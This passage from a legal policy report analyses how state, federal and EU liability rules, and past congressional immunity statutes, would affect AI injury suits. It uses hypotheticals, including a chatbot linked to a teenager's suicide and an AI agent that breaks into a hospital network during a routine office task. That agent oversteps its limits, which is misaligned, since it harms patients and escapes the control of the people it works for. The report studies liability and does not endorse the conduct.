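California has enacted two laws that help plaintiffs, both in force since 1 January 2026. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

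Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The parents in the Gemini suit rely on this right. A savings clause leaves common-law claims in force.

The parents of the 16-year-old could prove that a protocol or crisis referral was missing, instead of proving a defect or general carelessness. They would first have to show that a general-purpose chatbot counted as a companion chatbot, which seems plausible after months of intimate conversation. If the developer had a protocol that worked badly, it could argue that it had complied, and the parents would still need negligence law.

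AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no new claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that they took ordinary care or that the plaintiff was partly at fault, as Humanoid Liability's *AI legislation* explains.

In the hospital attack, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing that the agent caused the harm on its own, which was already a weak defence. The developer could still make the stronger argument that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour, though the two arguments may sound much alike to a jury.

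### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted two bills for state legislatures. Both would preserve negligence, product liability and other existing claims. They would also go further than AB 316 by ruling out the defence that a model acted "unexpectedly".

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would place frontier models under a state's existing product liability law. A model would count as a product even if its developer delivered it as a service, and the developer would count as the manufacturer. To shift responsibility to someone who altered the model, the developer would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm.

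The plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, but the bill sets out factors for courts to weigh. They would consider whether a person could realistically have understood, directed and stopped the model in time, whether the developer had maintained reasonable safeguards against misuse, and whether it had tested the model properly before release.

Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If the developer in the mass poisoning could not produce its safeguard tests, the court could infer that the tests would have hurt its case. The developer holds the families' best evidence, so this rule might help them as much as any change to the definition of a defect.

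The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would declare frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity, a common-law category that includes blasting with explosives. People who carry on such activities are liable for the resulting harm however careful they were, so plaintiffs would not have to prove a defect. Judges could extend the category to AI without the bill, but they would normally consider several factors first, including how common the activity is and whether reasonable care would remove the danger.

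In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is locked inside a few laboratories. Its rule would apply only to catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

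The mass poisoning killed 60 people, so the families would need to show that at least 500 victims suffered substantial injuries or illness, or argue that the attack disrupted the city's food supply badly enough to count as the last kind of harm. They would also face a dispute over whether the poisoner's crime breaks the chain of causation, because the bill does not address deliberate misuse by someone else. The institute's leading example is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon, which suggests that such misuse should not break the chain.

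The deaths and injuries needed to meet the thresholds can come from all of one developer's models over twelve months, rather than from one disaster. If a developer's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, the parents of the 16-year-old might be able to sue under a law written for catastrophes. They would have to prove that the chatbots caused the other deaths too, which would be extremely difficult for one family but perhaps possible in a large coordinated case.

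The ARCH Act would hold every frontier developer that contributed to a model jointly liable. A developer that released a model's weights (the numbers that let others run and modify it) would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. These rules address the panel's worry about models that several parties have modified. Deployers, universities and ordinary users would be exempt from the new claim, but victims could still sue them under existing law.

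### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union has chosen product liability as well. Its revised directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

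The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

Within its field, the European directive displaces more law than the AI LEAD Act would. Member states generally may not keep product liability rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive's, whereas the American bill would set a minimum. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it would help the injured patients but not the hospital as a company.

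### The hospital claim under three rules

Suppose the developer in the hospital attack had tested its agent thoroughly and installed every safeguard its competitors used, but the agent still broke into the network. The table compares what the three patients and the hospital would have to prove.

| | Ordinary negligence | AI LEAD Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes for careless design or warnings; no for a dangerous defect | No |
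| A defect | No | Yes, for the dangerous-defect ground | No |
| A safer alternative design | Not formally, but usually needed in practice | Yes for careless design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable | No |
| Causation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A minimum scale of harm | No | No | Yes |
| The hospital's $40 million | Doubtful, because of the economic loss rule | Probably unavailable, because companies cannot sue | Probably available if the harm meets the threshold |
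| Time to sue | Depends on the state | Four years from discovery | Six years from discovery |

The patients would probably lose a negligence claim, because the developer did what a reasonable company would have done. They could argue that the whole industry was careless, as the tugboat owners were in *The T.J. Hooper*, but they would need to identify a precaution the industry should have adopted.

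Under the AI LEAD Act, the plaintiffs would have a realistic chance on the fourth ground. They would argue that an agent that attacks a hospital when given a routine office task is defective and unreasonably dangerous, however well its developer tested it. The developer would answer that no known method prevents every such failure, and that a product is not defective merely because it can cause harm. The bill does not define "defective condition" for this ground, so a judge would have to choose between the two arguments.

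The ARCH Act would make that argument irrelevant but raise a dispute over scale. The attack falls far short of the bill's numerical thresholds, so the patients would have to show a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill borrows a federal definition that covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect. One hospital in a large city might not qualify. The bill also covers assets whose disruption would be debilitating for the state's own public health or safety, and the only trauma centre in a thinly populated state could well meet that test. Patients with identical injuries could therefore get different results depending on where the hospital was.

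Unlike its patients, the hospital would have to rely on state tort law to recover its $40 million unless Congress amended the AI LEAD Act's list of private plaintiffs. The bill covers financial injury, and its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list mentions only individuals. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the Supreme Court held that "individual" in a federal statute ordinarily means a human being, and the bill lists individuals and corporations separately.

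## What happened to tort law in other industries when Congress stepped in

Congress has decided before whether people injured by an industry could keep suing it under state tort law. It barred, capped or replaced claims over nuclear accidents, vaccines, online posts, guns and light aircraft, but let claims over cigarettes, asbestos and cars continue.

### Nuclear accidents

Congress gave the nuclear industry liability protection before any major accident or lawsuit. In the 1950s, utilities and reactor suppliers would not build commercial plants without a limit on their liability, and insurers would cover only part of the cost of a bad accident. Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, partly for Cold War reasons, and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957.

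The Price-Anderson Act lets victims of nuclear accidents claim damages but caps the total and arranges the money in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5 per cent surcharge. Together, the two layers limit the industry's liability for one accident to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment beyond that.

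Suppose an accident caused $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion would cost the owners $100 million per reactor. They wouldn't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the last of the money might not arrive until the fifth year.

In return for the cap on their liability, reactor owners must waive most of their defences after a severe release, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because it considered the scheme a fair substitute for ordinary tort remedies. In 1988 Congress turned suits over nuclear accidents into federal claims that still take most of their rules from state law. The change also covered pending suits over the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so those suits moved to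 federal court and continued there.

No American nuclear accident has come near the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap. Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million in current dollars. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public over $90 billion, and the act would provide only $47.8 billion for a similar accident in the United States. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy.

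Several writers have proposed the act as a model for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, though it concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, defended a similar scheme in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025).

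*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the practical objection that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". A radioactive release usually comes from an identifiable plant, but the hospital attack could look like a developer's failure, a customer's mistake or ordinary hacking.

Another difficulty is that there are few frontier developers. If five developers had to guarantee the $15 billion that the operators of 95 reactors now guarantee, each would be responsible for $3 billion, about 19 times the share for each reactor.

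### Vaccines

Congress protected vaccine manufacturers only after lawsuits had disrupted the supply. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to shortages.

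In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. An injured person files a petition against the government and does not have to prove a defect or carelessness. An official table lists injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the government must pay unless it can prove another cause. Otherwise the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. A tax of 75 cents on each dose funds the awards, and the program can pay the petitioner's lawyer even if a reasonable claim fails.

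Petitioners also give up some potential compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that the estate of someone who died receives a fixed $250,000, and that the programme cannot award punitive damages. Nobody can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 without first filing a petition. Petitioners can then sue if they reject the programme's judgment, or if they withdraw after 240 days without a decision.

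The right to sue that the 1986 vaccine act preserved turned out to be of little use. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a vaccination in 1992. After the act's compensation programme rejected her claim, her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the act barred all such design claims over side effects. Georgia's highest court had ruled the opposite way in 2008, and families and manufacturers had waited 25 years since the act passed for a final answer.

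Congress restricted existing plaintiffs less. The act's protection against design claims applied only to vaccines given after 1 October 1988. People with pending suits could continue them, or drop them and enter the programme.

By 1 August 2026 the programme had paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs it. The programme had found 13,310 petitions compensable and dismissed 13,360. Decisions take two to three years on average, although Congress wanted most made within 240 days. More than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025, and the law allows only eight officials to decide them.

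Congress offered injured people much less in 2005, when it gave immunity to companies that supply vaccines and medicines in public health emergencies. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) describes the separate fund for people those products injure, which has no judges, does not pay lawyers and allows no appeal to a court. By March 2026 the fund had decided 7,423 claims and found 135 eligible. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for verification organisations borrows from the same statute but comes with no fund.

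A vaccine-style programme would work poorly for chatbot injuries. Doctors record when a patient received a vaccine and when a seizure followed. But suicide has many possible causes, so officials would struggle to write a table of cases in which to presume that a chatbot was responsible.

### Online posts

In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a libel on one of its message boards. The judge reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it removed offensive messages. In 1991 a federal judge had treated CompuServe, which did not edit the posts at issue, more like a newsstand, liable only if it knew or should have known about a libel. The two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate.

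Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act nine months after the Prodigy ruling, without waiting for an appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* quotes the congressional report on the bill, which named that ruling, *Stratton Oakmont*, as a decision the bill would overrule. The statute bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

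Kenneth Zeran tested how far that protection went. In April 1995 an unidentified person posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats, and at one point abusive calls came about every two minutes. He argued that AOL became responsible once he told it about the hoax, which was essentially the newsstand rule.

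In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected Zeran's claim against AOL over advertisements someone else had posted. It held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so section 230 protected AOL even after the company knew about the posts. The statute applied even though the posts predated it, because Zeran sued after Congress passed it. Congress provided no compensation fund to replace his claim against AOL, but he could still sue whoever had posted the advertisements.

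Most federal appeals courts adopted this reasoning and extended it well beyond libel. In 2008, one court used section 230 to reject a negligence claim against MySpace after an adult allegedly met a child through the site and then abused the child. Some judges have since questioned *Zeran*, and courts now let some claims about product design proceed.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity credits section 230 with making countless businesses possible, but acknowledges that some courts have protected platforms that seemed complicit in illegal behaviour.

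The statute does little for chatbot developers, but its history is relevant to them. Congress acted in response to a single trial judge's ruling, and the courts then read one short sentence of the statute much more broadly than was needed to reverse that ruling.

### Guns

In 1998 New Orleans and Chicago sued the gun industry, and other cities followed. New Orleans argued that gunmakers should have fitted their guns with technology to stop anyone but the owner from firing them. Chicago accused the industry of creating a public nuisance by supplying illegal markets.

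The industry won most of these cases, but Ohio's supreme court let Cincinnati's suit go ahead in 2002. The next year, after a trial, a federal judge found that the industry had created a public nuisance, but he dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the NAACP, lacked standing.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun companies over other people's criminal or unlawful use of guns and gives victims nothing in return. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) reports that supporters argued a single successful suit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of 10 million tort suits over a decade had involved the industry.

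Congress also ordered courts to dismiss pending suits "immediately", in a passage quoted by Congressional Digest's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*. Gary, Indiana, kept its 1999 suit going for two more decades, but the case apparently ended on 29 December 2025, according to the Buckeye Firearms Association's *Only remaining municipal gun-industry lawsuit grinds to final defeat*. The state legislature helped defeat the suit by backdating its own immunity law to August 1999.

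The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act also bars some suits over accidental shootings. In 2025, Pennsylvania's supreme court dismissed a suit against a gunmaker over one teenager's accidental shooting of another (Fogleman, *Dueling Gun Company Liability Decisions Land Alongside Tariffs*).

The act's most important exception lets victims sue a company that knowingly broke a state or federal law on selling or marketing guns and thereby caused the harm. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's claim that gun companies had assisted traffickers did not meet that test. Since 2021, ten states have passed laws designed to fit the exception by setting rules for the industry that victims can enforce, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *New ABA Resolution About Civil Liability for Gun Companies* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld New York's law. Gunmakers have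 asked the Supreme Court to stop such laws, according to *Gunmakers Petition High Court to Halt Illegitimate Attacks on Firearms Industry* (2026) from NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm.

The gun statute closely resembles the White House's proposal to stop states from penalising AI developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct". In the mass poisoning, a similar statute would let the developer avoid liability by blaming the poisoner, unless the families could show that an exception applied, for instance by proving that the developer had knowingly broken a safety law.

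Gun makers are an imperfect comparison for AI developers. Congress said it was protecting companies whose guns had worked as "designed and intended", but a model that helps a poisoner despite safeguards meant to stop him has not worked as intended.

### Light aircraft

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, a statute of repose, bars suits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft over accidents more than 18 years after delivery, even if the defect was there from the start. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed liability costs for planes built decades earlier, although fuel prices, recession and a glut of used aircraft also reduced sales. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, promised to start again if the bill passed, and resumed production after it did.

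Suppose a plane delivered in 1970 crashed in 1995 because of its original fuel tank. The passengers' families could not sue the plane's manufacturer. If a defective fuel pump installed in 1990 had caused the crash instead, they could still sue the pump's manufacturer, because a new part has its own 18-year period for lawsuits.

The act does not protect a manufacturer that concealed a defect from the aviation regulator, and it does not bar suits by people injured on the ground. Suits already filed when it became law could continue, and precedents on defective aircraft still applied to newer planes. But the act gave families no other remedy for the claims it barred.

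A long repose period would do little for AI developers now, because they replace their models every few months. It could eventually protect a developer that publishes a model's weights, since other people might use them for years. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act has a similar but much shorter limit of five years.

### Tobacco, asbestos and cars

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954 and lost almost every case for forty years. The companies' position worsened in the 1990s, when states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers and internal documents became public. In 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years if Congress would end class actions, bar punitive damages for past conduct and cap their yearly payments to plaintiffs.

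Senator John McCain's 1998 bill raised the amount tobacco companies would pay to $516 billion and gave them less protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support, and senators voted to remove the cap on liability. The bill died in June, when a motion to end debate got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. That November, 46 states settled their own claims for about $206 billion, leaving individual smokers free to sue. When Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco in 2009, it expressly preserved state product liability law.

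By 2002 about 730,000 people had sought compensation for asbestos injuries, and more than 70 companies eventually went bankrupt. A Senate bill would have replaced most lawsuits, including most pending ones, with a $140 billion fund paid for by companies and their insurers. A person with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, would have received $1.1 million without proving fault. Critics feared that the fund would run out of money. In February 2006 the bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to overcome a budget objection. Victims still sue solvent companies and file claims with trusts set up by bankrupt ones.

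Congress chose to regulate cars without displacing tort law. It passed a safety statute in 1966 in response to rising road deaths and Ralph Nader's criticism of the industry, and included a savings clause that kept common-law liability in place. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court cited the statute when it held that carmakers must design cars to protect people in a crash, not only to avoid causing one. Tort law and federal standards developed together for decades, although *Geier* later showed that federal regulation could still defeat some claims.

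### The eight cases compared

The dates of the first major suits are approximate, and for nuclear power there were none before the statute.

| Case | First major suits | Congress acted | Gap | Trigger | Claims barred or capped | What victims got | Pending suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | None | 1957 | None | Companies would not build without a cap | Damages above the cap | Pooled insurance; usually no need to prove fault after a severe release | None in 1957 |
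| Vaccines | 1978 | 1986 | 8 years | Manufacturers left the market | Design claims and many warning claims | A no-fault fund | Plaintiffs could continue or enter the fund |
| Online posts | 1991 | 1996 | 5 years | The ruling against Prodigy | Most claims over users' posts | Nothing | Later suits over older posts failed |
| Guns | 1998 | 2005 | 7 years | Suits by cities | Most claims over criminal misuse | Nothing | Courts had to dismiss them |
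| Light aircraft | Late 1970s | 1994 | About 15 years | Production collapsed | Claims over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old | Nothing | Continued |
| Tobacco | 1954 | Bill failed in 1998 | 44 years | Suits by states | None | No federal fund; states settled | Continued |
| Asbestos | 1969 | Bill failed in 2006 | 37 years | Mass claims and bankruptcies | None | No federal fund; bankruptcy trusts pay some claims | Continued |
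| Cars | 1916 | 1966 | 50 years | Road deaths | None in the statute's words | Federal safety standards | Continued |

### What the pattern suggests for AI

Court losses do not explain which industries Congress protected. Tobacco and asbestos companies got no immunity, though they paid plaintiffs and states vastly more than gunmakers, whom Congress did protect. Congress capped nuclear companies' liability before they had lost a major case.

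A threat to supply explains the cases better. In each of the five industries it protected, Congress wanted the product to stay available, and companies could argue that lawsuits might prevent that. Few legislators wanted to protect the supply of asbestos, and McCain's bill was meant to reduce smoking. Carmakers could not credibly threaten to stop selling cars.

On this view, AI developers do not yet have a strong case for immunity, because they have continued to release new models while families sue them. Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits threaten the wider industry, since the company blamed regulation and its operations as well as legal problems. The case for immunity would become much stronger if insurers refused to cover frontier developers. Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe resembles the argument for the Price-Anderson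 Act. Developers could also appeal to national security, as supporters of nuclear power did.

Whether victims get anything in return for limits on their tort claims seems to depend on who directly caused the harm. Congress provided compensation for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, where the product itself does the damage, but not for harms from online posts and guns, where victims could in theory sue another wrongdoer. The aircraft statute is an exception, because passengers lost claims over defective planes and got nothing. If the pattern held for AI, the hospital's patients would be more likely to get a compensation fund than the families in the mass poisoning, even though the other wrongdoer in the families' case has no money.

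In the four industries where lawsuits came before the protective statute, Congress took between five and about fifteen years to act. The first prominent chatbot suit was filed in October 2024, so Congress would be acting unusually fast if it displaced those claims now. But the intervals depend on where the count starts. Congress passed section 230 nine months after the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, and created the vaccine programme about thirty years after the first polio vaccine suits in the 1950s.

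Congress displaced tort law in five of the eight well-known cases, but that does not give AI developers a 63 per cent chance of the same result, because industries often ask for immunity and their failures attract less attention. *Industries line up in Washington seeking immunity through preemption of state laws* (Lipsen, 2025) lists bills to protect manufacturers of infant formula and stone kitchen countertops. Lipsen runs the plaintiffs' lawyers' association that opposes these bills, so the descriptions are partisan, but a fair count would have to include such bills if they fail. It would also have to include products such as opioids and talc, over which companies faced enormous litigation without a federal statute barring the claims.

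In 1999 Congress limited lawsuits over computer failures caused by the year changing to 2000, before most of the expected failures could happen. This shows that Congress can protect software companies in advance. But the statute exempted claims for personal injury and death, which matter most in the chatbot cases.

The history is more useful as evidence of whether protective statutes last once they pass. Members of Congress have proposed repealing all or part of the gun immunity law in every Congress since 2013, without success. Repeal would still leave similar state laws in place in 32 states, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law. Congress has extended the deadline for new reactors to be covered under Price-Anderson five times, most recently to the end of 2065. It has narrowed section 230 only slightly, mainly in 2018, when it allowed some claims over sex trafficking.

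## What would become of the chatbot rulings

A statute that changes tort law can leave later plaintiffs with little use for earlier court decisions, even though it does not erase them. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway decided that, under Florida law, an app can be a product and a developer must take care when it creates a foreseeable risk. Legislatures can change both rules. She also considered whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. No legislature can overrule the courts on that question, so developers will be able to raise it under almost any bill.

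### Five possible outcomes

The rulings would no longer have any effect if Congress abolished the claims they allowed, as it did in a case about guns. In August 1999 a gunman wounded five people at a Jewish community centre in Los Angeles and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. Ileto's mother and some of the wounded sued companies that had made and distributed the guns. In 2003 a federal appeals court let their negligence and nuisance claims go ahead under California law. Two years later Congress passed the gun industry's immunity statute, and its supporters named this suit as one they wanted to stop.

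The plaintiffs relied on the statute's exception for companies that knowingly break a law on selling or marketing guns. They argued that carelessness broke a statute because California had written its negligence law into its Civil Code. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) because California's judges had kept developing negligence law after the legislature codified it, and Congress wanted to stop judges from expanding liability. No court had overruled the 2003 decision, but victims could no longer use it against Glock.

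Congress can abolish a claim by changing a few words in a statute. The federal car safety statute provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt" anyone from common-law liability. A May 2026 amendment published by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would change this to "exempts" for claims that a carmaker should have exceeded the standard. A later Congress could reverse a generous savings clause in an AI statute in the same way.

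A claim can also survive only against some defendants or for some victims. The gun statute protects federally licensed companies, so the Ileto plaintiffs could continue their suit against a Chinese manufacturer that had no licence. Under AI bills, a claim's survival is more likely to depend on the victim's age.

A statute can instead adopt the rulings' reasoning. The AI LEAD Act would go further than Judge Conway by treating every AI system as a product, since she excluded claims arising from ideas and expressions within the app. Under the Act, developers would have to seek that limit through a First Amendment defence. Judges can keep developing a rule after a legislature has written it down. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the California Supreme Court abandoned the rule that a victim's own carelessness barred any recovery, although the Civil Code appeared to contain it. Judges would have less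 freedom under the AI LEAD Act because it sets out detailed tests.

Congress could also replace the state claim with a federal one and tell judges to borrow state law, as it did for nuclear accidents. Courts would then still rely on state rulings to decide many cases. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach only for the narrow claim it allows against verification organisations. The AI LEAD Act would add a federal claim without ending the state ones, and judges could consult the chatbot rulings to interpret terms the bill leaves undefined, such as "defective condition".

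Finally, chatbot tort claims could survive in law but rarely be brought if plaintiffs' lawyers came to prefer a statutory claim like the one in California's companion chatbot law. The same could happen without a new statute if developers settled every strong case. *Garcia* might then remain the leading decision for years, although no higher court had examined it.

### The three claims under four statutes

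None of the four texts in the table would abolish any of the three test claims, and only SB 53 is in force. The table covers damages claims by the injured people against the developer and anyone who assessed its model. "Limited" means the plaintiffs would lose a useful argument or a possible defendant but could still sue the developer.

| | Teenager's suicide | Hospital attack (patients) | Mass poisoning |
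|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unchanged: outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Strengthened: a late report or broken safety promise is evidence | Strengthened: a broken safety promise is evidence |
| RISE Act | Unchanged: no professional was using the chatbot | Unchanged: no professional was serving a client | Unchanged: the poisoner was not a professional |
| FRONTIER Act | Unchanged: states keep design claims and child protection | Limited: patients lose the argument about SB 53's reporting deadline | Limited: assessors are nearly immune, and developers can challenge the duty to warn |
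| AI LEAD Act | Strengthened: the chatbot counts as a product | Strengthened: one ground needs no proof of carelessness | Strengthened: the bill covers foreseeable misuse, though courts may divide the damages |

The benefit under SB 53 is modest. The RISE Act would not change any of these claims, but it would probably end the claim against the developer in the misdiagnosis case.

### The line between minors and adults

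Nearly every proposal to override state AI laws makes some exception for child safety. Leake & Andersson note that President Trump's December 2025 order disclaimed any intention to preempt state child safety laws. The five-year moratorium that Cruz and Blackburn negotiated listed child online safety laws among those it would spare. The FRONTIER Act preserves state requirements "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms arising from AI use.

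These exceptions differ, and Carson (2026), in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, points out that the White House framework would exempt only "generally applicable laws protecting children". Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised several preemption proposals, but the quoted wording supports the point. California's companion chatbot law regulates AI specifically, so it would probably not qualify. The parents of the 16-year-old would then have no more protection than an adult's family.

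Under the FRONTIER Act, the parents could rely on two exceptions. The exception for general laws fits their negligence claim better, because the claim rests on a duty that everyone owes. If a court decided that some duty was too specific to AI to count as general, the parents could still argue that it protected minors, though an adult's family could not.

An exemption for minors would not cover most of the people in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, two of the eight cases in the petition involve minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The three others who died were 23, 26 and 48. If Congress barred claims over users' self-harm but exempted minors, Lacey's family could continue its case, but the family of Shamblin, who was 23, would lose its claim. Both families accuse OpenAI of breaking the same criminal statute on encouraging suicide.

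The FRONTIER Act's exception would not necessarily cover every injured child. The mass poisoning might kill children, but a duty to keep dangerous instructions from a poisoner protects everyone and does not relate "specifically" to minors. The bill's examples, which include sexual content, parental controls and age verification, concern children who use AI themselves.

If Congress combined a strong exception for minors with a broad limit on other claims, little besides the chatbot rulings would survive. The White House's recommendation on a "third party's unlawful conduct" could supply only part of that limit, because it threatens only the claim of the families in the mass poisoning. Congress would need a further provision on harm caused by autonomous agents to limit the hospital patients' claim as well.

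The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not create this split for claims about design or careless release, because it leaves those claims alone whatever the victim's age. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that more protective state laws would survive under the version Trahan outlined on 19 November 2026, so the exception would matter even less.

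If only minors could sue, courts would build the law of AI injuries from cases about children, and some of those rules would be of little use to anyone else. Megan Garcia's failure-to-warn claim depended on the premise that, if warned, she would have kept her son off the app. A duty to verify users' ages would not help a hospital. Under the AI LEAD Act, developers would not have to warn of "open and obvious" risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

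### Why a product ruling could still carry over

A ruling that software is a product would be useful well beyond children's cases. A court that treats a model as a product when a 16-year-old talks to it would struggle to call it a service when it powers an office agent, because the user's age has no bearing on whether software is a product. Courts have already extended this reasoning across industries. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as applying to a chatbot the analysis that courts had developed for social media platforms.

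The hospital patients could use such a ruling more easily than many chatbot plaintiffs could. They are complaining about what an agent did, so Conway's exclusion of ideas and expressions would be a weak defence. They also have physical injuries. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal judge in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because state law requires physical injury for product liability. A chatbot user who suffered only psychological harm could lose for the same reason.

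The chatbot rulings would help the families in the mass poisoning less. The model gave the poisoner information, which is close to what Conway excluded. Rulings about self-harm also don't settle when a developer is responsible for someone else's crime. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The families would need a court to reject that argument more than they would need a ruling on product status.

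Plaintiffs may not need the product ruling if they can prove negligence. The California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, and the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms' features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But neither theory helps if a statute bars the whole claim. For example, if a statute barred suits over cyberattacks, a plaintiff could not revive one by showing that the agent was a product.

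### Whether chatbot rules would stay "generally applicable"

Many federal proposals would spare generally applicable law. The chatbot rulings so far fit that description, because they apply ordinary tort rules to a new technology. Developers could argue that this will change as the cases accumulate:

1. An exception for general law protects the particular rule a court applies, not the whole area of law it comes from.
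2. Chatbot cases will produce rules that only AI developers can break, such as a duty to alert someone when a user describes a suicide plan.
3. A rule that only AI developers can break targets AI developers, whether a legislature or a court made it.

If all three premises are right, federal law could override the new rules while leaving the rest of negligence law in place.

Arbitration law offers the best support for looking at the particular rule. The Federal Arbitration Act makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable, except on grounds that apply to any contract. California's courts had used one of those grounds, a doctrine against grossly unfair terms, to develop a rule against many class-action waivers in consumer contracts. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act overrode this rule, even though the doctrine behind it was general. *Riegel* also favours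 developers, because the Court barred ordinary tort claims despite a federal regulation that spared some state requirements "of general applicability".

Plaintiffs can answer that *Concepcion* depended on Congress's aim of promoting arbitration, and that a bill on safety documents and audits need not aim to protect developers from negligence suits. They can also cite *Altria*, in which Maine's general ban on deception survived. Whether the premise holds will depend on the statute's wording and purpose.

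The prediction that courts will make rules for AI alone is less certain. Judges usually state the duty as reasonable care and let a jury decide whether the defendant met it, so a verdict against one developer does not impose a fixed rule on the next. Courts that set more specific rules sometimes later limit them. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a driver who could not tell whether a train was coming had to get out of his car and look. It limited that rule seven years later in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, where Justice Benjamin Cardozo warned against turning such precautions into rules of law.

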